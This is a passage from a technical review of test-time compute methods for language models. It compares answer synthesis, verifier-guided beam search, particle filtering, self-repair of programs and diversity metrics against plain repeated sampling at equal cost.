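| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Reading four wrong solutions made the model less likely to reach a correct answer than when it started fresh. It still succeeded sometimes, but those successes are not evidence that it benefited from combining partial ideas. It also wrote much less, about 1,700 tokens compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt. Solutions to other problems lowered accuracy too, so the content of the wrong solutions may not be the main cause of the drop.

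Synthesis should have its largest advantage over voting in the middle row, because a lone correct answer rarely wins a vote, but Farmanfarmaian's test could not rule out chance there. The model can combine candidates, at least on an artificial task where two wrong candidates each supplied half of the answer. It succeeded 77% of the time on that task, while fresh attempts never succeeded.

None of this undermines the Thomson result. Fusion beat the single-sample baseline, which a fresh attempt would only match on average, so its gain must come from the candidates or from the wording of the synthesis prompt. It is unclear from the scores whether the model combined answers or just picked a good one.

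In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) sampled up to 64 answers from three models with two to three billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning, and returned the most central answer in the largest group. This raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points in mathematics, where they compared final answers, but added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale for open-ended prompts.

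They attribute the difference to a lack of variety. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", one model gave 64 answers that began the same way, and nearly all of them fell into a single group. They think no selection rule could help much when the answers are so similar.

Their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Their method selects the most typical answer, which may not be the best, and their judge graded only answers that some rule had selected, so a much better answer in the pool could have gone ungraded. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their grouping also counts answers with the same layout as similar even when the substance differs.

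### Whether verification or coverage runs out first

Many researchers see verification as the bottleneck. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, describes repeated sampling as revealing large potential gains that only a reliable selector can realize. The next table tests this view by splitting failures into two kinds. Its last two rows use Brown and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

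| Task and selection rule | Candidates | No correct candidate | Correct candidate not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF-POT programming, public examples | 3 | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| SELF-POT programming, judge with fallback | 3 | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| SELF-POT mathematics, judge with fallback | 3 | 28.4% | 7.9% |
| MATH, best of three rules | 100 | 17.1% | 42.4% |
| MATH, best of three rules | 10,000 | 1.6% | 57.0% |

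Coverage is the larger problem in every row with three candidates, and selection is the larger problem in those with a hundred or more. This is partly because extra candidates can only raise coverage, so unless conversion keeps up, some coverage failures become selection failures. A wide gap between the accuracy of the selected answers and pass@128 shows that a system with 128 candidates needs a better selector, but it is weak evidence about what a system with only three needs.

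The gain from each step matters more than the size of the gap when deciding what to buy next. In SELF-POT's programming pools, replacing the original judge with public examples added 77 correct submissions and saved money, while the third program added five. In mathematics, the judge selected 186 correct answers. A perfect selector would have found 23 more, and the other 83 problems had no correct answer to select.

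More samples would probably solve some of those 83, but the compute needed for each additional problem would rise steeply. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that extra compute has little effect on a benchmark that is too easy, or on one that is uniformly hard, because correct solutions to hard problems rarely appear. A researcher could therefore make either bottleneck appear by choosing a suitable benchmark.

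A diverse pool can also have low coverage, since its many different approaches may all fail. Ahmed and Elafifi found that a base model gave much more varied answers than its instruct version, but voting over them scored below a single answer from the instruct model. Raising the instruct model's temperature to 1.5 lowered quality by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 of that. More variety improves coverage only if it includes approaches that the model can carry out well.

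## Experiments on search steered by a verifier during generation

Verifier-guided search uses its compute to extend the partial solutions that score highest. This avoids finishing bad solutions when the scores are accurate, but inaccurate scores can make the search drop a good one early.

### Beam search, tree search and particle filtering

Beam search with a process reward model (PRM) has two settings, the number of partial solutions, $N$, and the number of continuations of each partial solution it keeps, $M$.

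1. Sample $N$ first steps.
2. Score each partial solution with the PRM.
3. Keep the $N/M$ with the highest scores.
4. Sample $M$ next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to $N$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete, then choose among them as in Best-of-N.

Tree search, unlike beam search, can return to earlier branches. In *Monte Carlo tree search*, the program estimates the value of a partial solution by completing it, then divides its computation between branches with high values and branches it has rarely tried. *Lookahead search*, a simpler related method, is beam search in which the model writes up to $k$ further steps before the PRM scores a partial solution. This takes up to $k+1$ times as much computation.

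*Particle filtering* replaces the cutoff in step 3 with random sampling. Each partial solution is a *particle* with a weight based on its PRM score. After each step, the filter *resamples* by drawing $N$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A high-scoring particle may be drawn several times, and a low-scoring one can still be drawn. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) uses this method and describes resampling as a natural balance between exploiting promising hypotheses and exploring uncertain ones.

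### How an early error removes an approach

In the list puzzle, suppose a model's first line is either "both missing items stood third" or "both missing items are small". It writes the line about position a quarter of the time, and half of the programs that follow from it are correct. Programs that follow from the line about size are never correct.

Beam search with $N=8$ and $M=4$ samples eight first lines, say two about position and six about size. If the PRM gives the position lines 0.6 and the size lines 0.8, the search keeps two size lines and writes four programs from each. All eight programs remove small numbers, and later scoring cannot recover the position idea. Best-of-N would have finished all eight solutions, including the two about position. The same scoring error could still make it return the wrong program, but the pool might contain a correct one that a better check could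 find.

The next table shows coverage in this example. In the last column, the PRM scores the wrong kind of line higher on 20% of such problems.

| $N$ | Independent samples | Beam search, scores always right | Beam search, scores wrong on 20% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 64% | 51% |
| 8 | 66% | 88% | 70% |
| 16 | 88% | 99% | 79% |
| 32 | 99% | 100% | 80% |

With occasional errors, steering helps when there are few samples but hurts when there are many. Coverage with steering levels off at 80% because a larger budget adds both size lines and position lines, and the size lines still fill every place.

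### Beam search against independent samples

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition mathematics problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by PRM scores.

Beam search clearly beat Best-of-N at small budgets but often fell below it at large ones. Lookahead search generally did worse than both for the same compute. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat Best-of-N, and on the hardest level no method made much progress.

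They attribute the decline to search exploiting the PRM's errors. Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Choosing the better method for each difficulty level nearly matched Best-of-N while using a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

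Yu, Li and Wang measured coverage instead of the accuracy of the chosen answer in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They tested two 7-billion-parameter models with two kinds of verifier, a PRM that judges whether each step is correct and a value model that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution. The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark. In the last column, the training data left out the hardest level.

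| Verifier and number of complete solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

On MATH, independent sampling overtook search with the value model at only four solutions. On the easier GSM8K, it had overtaken search with the PRM by the time each method had generated 16. The comparison favors beam search, which used far more compute for the same number of complete solutions because it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept. The PRM's larger deficits may be partly due to its training data, which Yu and colleagues found noisy.

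These results seem to contradict Snell and colleagues, who found beam search most useful on fairly hard problems. The studies' different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. On a hard problem, a large pool of independent samples may contain one correct answer that a reward model cannot pick out. Beam search could miss that answer on some problems and still return more correct answers overall. When a proof checker or good tests check the final answers, coverage is the measure that matters, and the case for steering is weaker by that measure.

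Yu and colleagues also traced where searches with the value model failed. They completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the model had produced valid partial solutions and the search had discarded all of them at some step.

They then replaced the strict cutoff with random selection weighted by score. On the hardest level, unseen in training, this raised by 5 to 11 percentage points the share of steps at which a valid partial solution survived. The highest temperature they tried, 10, worked best on that level. At that temperature, a partial solution with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be selected as one with a score of 0. So almost uniform selection preserved valid partial solutions better than the verifier's ranking did. They did not test whether this also raised the final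 coverage of a whole search.

Widening the beam can also fail to improve accuracy when there is no verifier. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) ranked partial answers by the model's own probabilities. With eight open models, accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions stayed flat or fell as the beam widened.

### Many copies of one ancestor

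Particle filtering can be as harsh as a cutoff when one particle has most of the weight. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four particles weighted 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. If the filter makes four independent draws, there is an 85% chance that all four new particles are copies of the first. The copies can diverge in later steps, but they share everything written so far, including any mistaken choice of approach.

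Such lopsided weights are common early in a solution, when they are least justified. Giannone and colleagues found that a PRM overestimated the chance of success of 1,000-token partial solutions. They call the result *premature exploitation*.

Resampling loses ancestors even when all weights are equal. A given particle is missed by all $N$ independent draws with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, so the expected number of survivors is

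$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^N\right),$$

or 10.3 out of 16. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep the Lineages Alive* that the usual health check misses this loss. That check is the *effective sample size*, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ are the weights. In the four-particle example it is 1.08 before resampling. Afterwards all weights are equal and it returns to 4, the maximum, even if every particle is a copy of the first.

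The correction that Giannone and colleagues propose flattens the weights when the effective sample size is low. It raises each weight to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, with

$$\tau=\max\left\{1,\;\frac{N}{\text{effective sample size}}\left(1-\frac tS\right)\right\}$$

at step $t$ of at most $S$. At the start of a search, the four weights become about 0.52, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.15, and the chance that four independent draws all copy the first particle drops from 85% to 7%. An optional addition, look-ahead modulation, writes and scores one trial step from each particle before resampling.

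They tested the methods on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The table shows average accuracy over budgets of 2 to 32 solutions.

| Model and year | Best-of-N | Particle filter | With flattening | With flattening and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0% | 12.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8% | 16.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8% | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
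| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4% | 18.6% | 20.8% | 23.0% |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so most of these gains amount to one or two problems at most. The averages that Giannone and colleagues report suggest that flattening has a greater advantage at large budgets, although they write that the advantage is greatest at small ones. Flattening beat the plain filter in all eight combinations of model and year they tested when they weighted the average towards large budgets, but the plain filter won in four when they weighted it towards small budgets.

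With Qwen2.5-1.5B and 32 solutions, Best-of-N took an average of 117 seconds per problem, beam search 185, the plain filter 198, flattening 272, and flattening with look-ahead 304. Best-of-N could have drawn more than twice as many samples in the time flattening took, so comparisons at an equal number of solutions overstate the benefit of steering.

Ahmadi and colleagues change the resampling step by using an existing method called Chopthin. It splits heavy particles into copies, leaves medium-weight ones unchanged, and randomly removes some light ones, raising the weights of the light ones that remain. The new weights are still unequal, but the largest is at most about 5.8 times the smallest. Before each resampling, Ahmadi and colleagues also raise very low weights to $1/N$ of the highest.

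The experiments used diffusion language models, which fill in masked text in blocks instead of writing one token at a time. On GSM8K with one of the models, the number of original lineages that survived to the end rose from 5.2 to 10.0 out of 16. Coverage rose in all twelve settings, by 1.8 to 25.6 points. In some of these settings a PRM supplied the weights, so the resampling rule still matters when the verifier is trained.

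A related test used ordinary language models and favoured text to which the model itself assigned high probability. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026), Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues found that Chopthin raised coverage in 13 of 15 settings. Final accuracy improved less consistently. When both methods used majority voting, Chopthin beat standard resampling in nine settings and lost in four. For Qwen3-4B on MATH problems, the full method with 32 particles scored 81.8%, while a single ordinary sample scored 82.0%.

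*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves that even with a perfect PRM, standard particle filtering needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as the square root of the solution's length. A rejection step, which can discard a bad continuation and draw another, avoids this problem.

### Cheap drafts in image generation

A diffusion image model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Guided search scores half-finished images to choose which to continue. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand et al., 2026) compared three such methods with Best-of-N on three image models and three benchmarks, giving each method the same running time. Best-of-N won all nine comparisons.

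Earlier studies had mostly counted noise-removal steps and ignored the verifier, although one call to it can take longer than a step. When only steps were counted, one of the guided methods slightly outperformed Best-of-N on the smallest model at large budgets, but Best-of-N did better when time was measured instead.

Flash-BoN makes rough drafts quickly by stopping early and skipping or approximating parts of the computation, and uses the saved time to make more of them. It then picks the best draft and finishes only that one at full quality. It beat ordinary Best-of-N in all nine comparisons, with larger gains on the two bigger models.

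Rawal and colleagues also measured the diversity of each method's images with the Vendi score, which is 1 for a set of identical images and $n$ for $n$ completely different ones. The guided methods tended to have low diversity and lower quality, while Flash-BoN had the most diverse images. Diversity and quality correlated at 0.75 across methods and models. A larger pool can reach a higher Vendi score, so the correlation does not separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having more images.

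The result may not carry over to text. A rough image already shows the whole composition, but the first lines of a proof may reveal little about how it ends, and there is no equally direct way to draft a whole proof and then sharpen it. The compute requirements also differ, because a PRM can score a reasoning step in one pass, while the language model needs a separate pass to generate each of the step's hundreds of tokens.

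### The cost of checking every step

In text generation, much of the extra time is spent waiting. Beam search cannot choose which partial solutions to keep until all of them have finished their current step, so those with short steps wait for those with long ones. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured this wait in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* for a 3-billion-parameter model with four or eight beams. The median wait was about 20% to 55% of the running time, and it was longest on the hardest problems.

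Search with eight beams still raised the small model's accuracy on MATH problems from 60.6% to 76.2%, close to the 80.3% that a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored without search.

A system can avoid waiting by extending each partial solution before it knows whether it will keep that solution. With four beams, this doubled the number of active partial solutions from about three to six per request and required two to three times as many verifier calls. It was faster than waiting on a lightly loaded chip but slower when more than eight requests ran at once. Jeong and colleagues recover much of the loss by dropping hopeless branches early, scoring in larger batches, and computing shared text only once. Computing shared text once helps because many of the partial solutions are identical for several steps. This overlap also means that eight beams may contain far fewer than eight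 different ideas.

Verification takes much more compute if the verifier writes out its reasoning about every step. *GICA*, by Amiri, Venktesh V and colleagues, treats choosing which steps to check as a bandit problem. It shares information between related steps and looks for the top few candidates without checking everything. On three mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of exhaustive checking, with 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and 4.5 times less running time than competing bandit methods. GICA reduces the compute needed for step-by-step scores but doesn't make them more accurate. Better scores can also help, as SCORPIO's gain in programming tree search showed.

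## Experiments that compare refinement with fresh sampling at equal cost

Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism calls a model seven times. A majority vote over seven independent attempts would usually beat a single attempt too, so a gain over a single attempt doesn't show that the criticism helped. To test whether it did, a researcher has to compare Self-Refine with independent attempts that use the same total compute.

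*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared refinement with fresh sampling at equal token counts, using three Qwen2.5 models and 150 problems from each of two mathematics datasets. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% both with a single answer and with Self-Refine, which wrote nearly five times as many tokens. Voting over independent answers scored 73.0% with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine.

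Self-Refine was less accurate than voting in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.6 to 6.3 percentage points. In five of the six, its accuracy was identical to that of a single answer, despite using more tokens. SELF-POT's revisions had much the same effect. Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, in which a model judges its answer and, if it finds a mistake, reflects on it and tries again. The smallest model approved all its answers, so it never retried. A version that forced a retry did worse than voting at every model size.

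In these loops, the model's only feedback was its own evaluation. Programming offers better feedback because a system can run the tests and show the model what failed.

### Repairing programs with test results

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran an early equal-budget test of self-repair. A model wrote several first drafts, then received each failed draft with an error message, explained the fault and wrote a new program. The researchers counted both drafts and repairs, and compared the success rate with pass@k for the same number of fresh programs. The overall trends were the same when they counted tokens instead, which also included the explanations.

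The gains were small and uneven. On APPS, a set of competition-style problems, GPT-4 with ten drafts and one repair of each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, but only with the largest numbers of drafts. For every model, adding drafts helped more than adding repairs per draft, probably because with more drafts, one is more likely to be close to a correct program.

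Olausson and colleagues also found that repair and fresh sampling tend to succeed on the same problems. A stronger model repairs more of its failures on easy problems, but it is also more likely to solve those problems by starting again, so a high repair rate is weak evidence that repair works better than fresh sampling.

Better explanations helped much more. Sixteen programmers explained the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then tried to repair the programs using either their explanations or its own.

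| Problem level | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. Olausson and colleagues also report that the programmers suggested more large-scale changes. But among explanations that seemed correct, 29% of the programmers' and 27% of GPT-4's suggested such changes, so accuracy is the likelier reason the programmers' explanations worked better.

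In another experiment, a stronger model explained a weaker model's mistakes, and repair using those explanations beat fresh samples from the weaker model at every budget. The comparison was not fully equal in cost, since the stronger model could have written the programs itself.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, allowing up to four repairs per problem. Repair raised every model's pass rate, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, a similar set. The first two repairs produced most of the gain. On HumanEval, models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result.

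Arimbur compared repair with five fresh samples on HumanEval for four of the models. The last column is a rough estimate of what sampling would have used if it had stopped at the first program that passed.

| Model | Repair | Fresh samples | Tokens, repair | Tokens, samples | Tokens, samples with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | about 100,000 |
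| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | about 80,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | about 100,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | about 65,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than sampling and becomes more competitive as models improve. The token result depends on the two methods having different stopping rules. Repair stopped once a program passed the tests, while sampling always drew five programs, although it could have used the same tests to stop early. If it had, sampling would have used fewer tokens than repair for all four models, according to an estimate that assumes fresh samples pass as often as repair's first attempts did and all samples use the same number of tokens.

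The accuracy result is also fragile. With the 70B model, repair beat sampling by four problems. In another run with the same repair prompt, the model's score after two repairs was 3.1 points lower, which is more than that lead. Repair used greedy decoding while sampling used a temperature of 0.8, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repair.

*CoRefine* (2026) raises the same issue. Its refinement method uses confidence signals to decide when to stop, and the paper reports that it uses two to four times less compute than majority voting. The method averaged between 1.4 and 4.8 iterations, depending on the maximum allowed, while voting always used its full budget. A fairer comparison would let voting stop once the votes clearly agreed.

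### Choosing which program to refine

Olausson and colleagues gave every failed draft the same number of repairs. REx, the bandit method described earlier, instead favours programs that pass more tests and whose refinements have failed less often. Tang and colleagues compared it with three simpler strategies:

- Greedy search always refines the program that passes the most tests.
- Breadth-first search gives each program a fixed number of refinements before going deeper.
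- Fixed-width search writes a set number of drafts, then refines each line of descent in turn.

They tested these with GPT-4 on APPS, 40 ARC puzzles, and 38 software verification problems. In the verification problems, the model has to find a *loop invariant*, a condition that stays true every time a loop repeats and that lets a checker prove the program correct. The budget was 64 model calls per problem for ARC and 300 for the others.

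The best alternative needed about twice as many calls as REx on competition-level APPS problems, two to five times as many on loop invariants, and 1.1 to 1.6 times as many on ARC. REx saved no calls on introductory APPS problems. Greedy search with one setting ranked first on the two easier APPS levels by a combined measure of speed and final success. By the end of the budget, REx usually solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives. Its main practical advantage is that one setting worked well on all the harder tasks, while the best setting for the other strategies varied by task.

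On competition-level problems, fixed-width search did better with 25 drafts than with 100. This is consistent with the earlier advice to write many drafts, since 25 was the most that Olausson and colleagues allowed for repair. With 300 calls available, once there are enough good drafts, it may be better to use the remaining calls to refine them than to write more.

The three methods compared with REx all refine programs, so the experiment compares ways of refining but doesn't test whether refining is better than fresh sampling. *Wider or Deeper?* does include fresh sampling. Its method, AB-MCTS, adds an option called GEN to every node of the search tree. Choosing GEN at the root draws a fresh answer, and choosing it elsewhere refines the answer at that node. Each new score also updates the estimates for the nodes above it, so a successful refinement makes the search more likely to choose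 that branch again.

On programming and machine-learning engineering tasks with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, AB-MCTS outperformed repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search, which fixes the number of branches. This is some of the better evidence for combining breadth with depth. However, measuring the budget in calls would understate the compute used by refinement.

*Make Every Expansion Count* (October 2026) replaces such rules with a learned one. In its system, CodeTriage, a language model proposes three edits to each faulty program and describes each in words before writing any code. A second model, with 0.6 billion parameters, takes the test output, the diagnosis and the proposed edit, and predicts how many more steps a fix will take. The search then carries out the most promising edit anywhere in the tree.

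The researchers built 5,001 complete repair trees, each up to four edits deep, and replayed every policy on them. The table gives the average number of new programs each policy needed before it found a fix.

| Policy | Programs written |
|---|---|
| CodeTriage | 11.5 |
| AB-MCTS | 14.6 |
| REx | 14.9 |
| Random choice | 16.5 |
| Always the program that passes the most tests | 17.0 |
| Breadth-first | 17.1 |

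The greedy rule did no better than chance, so the number of tests a program passes is a poor predictor of how close it is to a fix. CodeTriage's cost rose by 22% when it was not given the text of the proposed edits.

The advantage shrank when the same small model guided eleven repair models it had not trained on. With 16 programs allowed, CodeTriage fixed 84.8% of the faulty programs and REx fixed 83.8%. Every search began with a given faulty program and could not discard it, and every replayed tree contained a fix. CodeTriage makes repair more efficient, but its searches were all set up this way, so the results can't show when a system should stop repairing and draw a new sample.

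### Diversity and the value of depth

Choraria and colleagues expect refinement to suit models with low diversity and fresh sampling to suit models with high diversity. They tested this on eight checkpoints from three model families, using 1,024 problems from the hardest level of the DeepMath mathematics dataset.

For the baseline, each checkpoint generated 16 independent solutions. For refinement, it generated 32 short openings, and a selection rule kept six that were probable and unlike one another. The checkpoint completed these six, which left ten of the 16 solutions for refinement. In self-refinement, it generated a critique of a failed solution and then a new solution. In entropy branching, it returned to points where the next-token entropy had been high and generated a different continuation. The table lists the checkpoints by their baseline coverage.

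| Checkpoint | 16 fresh solutions | Entropy branching | Self-refinement | Relative change, self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B instruct | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% | +39.1% |
| OLMo-3 7B instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% | +19.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% | +7.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% | +8.5% |
| OLMo-3 7B base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% | +3.8% |
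| Qwen-3 4B base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% | −28.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% | +0.5% |
| Nemotron-3 30B base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% | −10.3% |

All five instruct and RLVR checkpoints improved, but two of the three base models got much worse. The third, the OLMo base model, improved with both methods, which Choraria and colleagues did not predict.

They also measured diversity directly, using the Vendi score of up to 32 solutions to the same problem. Base models scored higher than their instruct versions in every family, whether the score compared wording or meaning. However, much of the base models' variety came from incorrect solutions, so a high score may reflect a variety of errors.

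The idea that diversity makes depth harmful fits the signs of the effects better than their sizes. Another measure in the paper is how far a model's solutions lie from their average in a space that represents meaning. Among the base models, this spread was 0.35 for Qwen, 0.40 for OLMo and 0.56 for Nemotron. If diversity made depth harmful, Qwen should have lost the least, but it lost the most. Nemotron instruct had a spread of 0.32, close to that of the Qwen base model, yet it had the largest gain and the Qwen base model had the largest loss.

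Starting accuracy predicts the changes about as well as model type. The rank correlation between baseline coverage and the relative change from self-refinement is about −0.9. A ceiling explains part of this, since a model at 93% can improve by at most 8% in relative terms, but it can't explain why a model would get worse. Qwen's base and instruct versions started almost level, at 90.0% and 91.2%, and only the base model got worse after self-refinement, which is some evidence that model type matters.

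Output length confounds the largest gain, which was for Nemotron instruct. This model often used up its limit of 11,264 tokens, and Choraria and colleagues say that this explains both its low baseline and its large improvement. A retry may have been more likely to finish, much as Farmanfarmaian's model wrote far less after reading earlier solutions. The RLVR checkpoints also needed the higher limit because they write at length. The gain for OLMo instruct, from 68.0% to 80.9%, has no known problem of this kind and is better evidence that depth can help.

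The losses may come from how the openings were selected rather than from refinement. The two refinement methods work quite differently, yet the Qwen base model scored about the same with both (63.8% and 64.1%). Both use six openings chosen by the same rule, which Choraria and colleagues had tuned on Qwen-3 4B. The rule favours unusual openings, which could hurt a base model whose unusual openings are often bad. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that completes the selected openings without refining anything.

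The feedback was poor throughout, because the model learned only that its solution was wrong and had to find the fault itself. Choraria and colleagues expect base models to need a stronger signal, such as a process reward model, but they did not test one. They also report that changing the prompts substantially altered the results. Their advice to test a search strategy on several kinds of model before recommending it is better supported than the claim that diversity determines which strategy works.

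### When one attempt is not enough

Refinement has the greatest advantage over fresh sampling when a solution has too many parts to get right at once. Suppose a program has ten parts and a fresh draft independently gets each one right half the time. About one draft in a thousand gets all ten right, so the chance that at least one of four fresh drafts is fully correct is about 0.4%.

Now suppose that each revision fixes a wrong part with probability 0.5 and breaks a correct one with probability 0.05. The formula for repeated revision gives each part an 87% chance of being right after three revisions. The chance that all ten are right is then $0.87^{10}$, or about 25%. Refinement does much better than fresh sampling here, even though it breaks some correct parts, because it keeps most of them. The advantage disappears if the fault lies in the approach that all ten parts share.

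Feedback can also supply information missing from the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 competitive programming problems on its first attempt and eight after repair. Arimbur attributes the first-attempt failures partly to the required input and output format. Fresh samples could well have repeated the formatting mistake, but this test did not include any.

*SimAuthor* (2026) provides the clearest win for refinement at equal token use. Its system writes scientific simulators and improves them over 100 attempts, which use about as many tokens as 380 independent programs. Averaged over six tasks, the iterative system scored 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the best of 380 independent programs and 0.40 for the best of 100. It led on every task, by 0.06 to 0.26. If each further 3.8-fold increase in sampling raised the score as much as the increase from 100 to 380 did, independent sampling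 would need roughly fifty times as many programs to catch up.

These tasks suit refinement unusually well because a simulator can earn a partial score and a search can build on small improvements. The experiment also compares a complete authoring system with plain sampling, so some of the lead may come from features of the system other than refinement.

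## Measurements of how varied the generated hypotheses are

Choraria and colleagues used the Vendi score to compare models with high and low diversity, so their conclusions depend on what that score measures. Measures of diversity differ mainly in whether they compare exact outputs, wording, meaning or approach.

### Counts, distances and the Vendi score

The crudest measures count distinct outputs, such as different final answers or equations. Others compare texts in pairs. *N-gram distance* is the share of short word sequences that appear in only one of the two texts. *Embedding distance* is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors a model assigns to the two texts.

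The Vendi score turns all the pairwise similarities in a pool into an effective number of different items. Let $K$ be the table of similarities among $n$ items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for items that have nothing in common. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

One pool of four programs for the list puzzle holds two identical programs that remove the third item and two identical programs that remove the smallest number. If the two kinds have similarity 0, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. In a second pool of four, all the programs remove the third item, but their code differs enough that every pair has similarity 0.5. The eigenvalues are then 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and the score is 2.9. The pool with one approach scores higher than the pool with two because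 the similarities came from the code rather than from what the programs do.

### Wording and approach

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* documents the same reversal in real solutions. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant with different algebra, and a third used another method with similar notation. Standard metrics rated the two discriminant solutions as less similar than the pair that used different methods.

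Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their approaches differ, since they all restate the conditions and format the answer. Rewording also increases the measured distance between solutions without adding new ideas. Light edits, such as writing $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$, were enough to make solutions with the same approach measure further apart than solutions with different approaches.

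To measure diversity at scale, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. On 80 pairs of solutions, its classifications matched the human labels 85% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. The researchers then tested five common metrics on equally sized sets of solutions. The metrics usually distinguished sets with two approaches from sets with one, but were much worse at distinguishing three from two or four from three. They can therefore detect a collapse to a single approach, but are poor at tracking a gradual loss of diversity.

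### Comparing solutions step by step

One of the five metrics was designed to look past wording. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, have a model summarize each solution in three to five steps. For each step $a_i$ of the shorter summary, the metric finds the closest step $b_j$ of the longer one, and then averages the distances:

$$D=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j\big(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\big).$$

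A solution that only spells out another in more detail therefore scores close to zero.

Ju and colleagues used the metric to pick the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems. A model judged that the two strategies differed in 53% of cases, compared with 40% for pairs picked using embeddings of the full texts and 27% for pairs picked at random. However, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* found the metric no better than simple overlap of word pairs at distinguishing approaches.

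Ju and colleagues also found that, in a dataset with at least ten usable solutions per problem, all the solutions to 58% of the problems followed essentially one strategy. They suspected that training on a single solution per problem teaches models to produce uniform solutions, so they fine-tuned a small model on 300 solutions, either one for each of 300 problems or three very different ones for each of 100 problems. The varied set raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 percentage points across three benchmarks.

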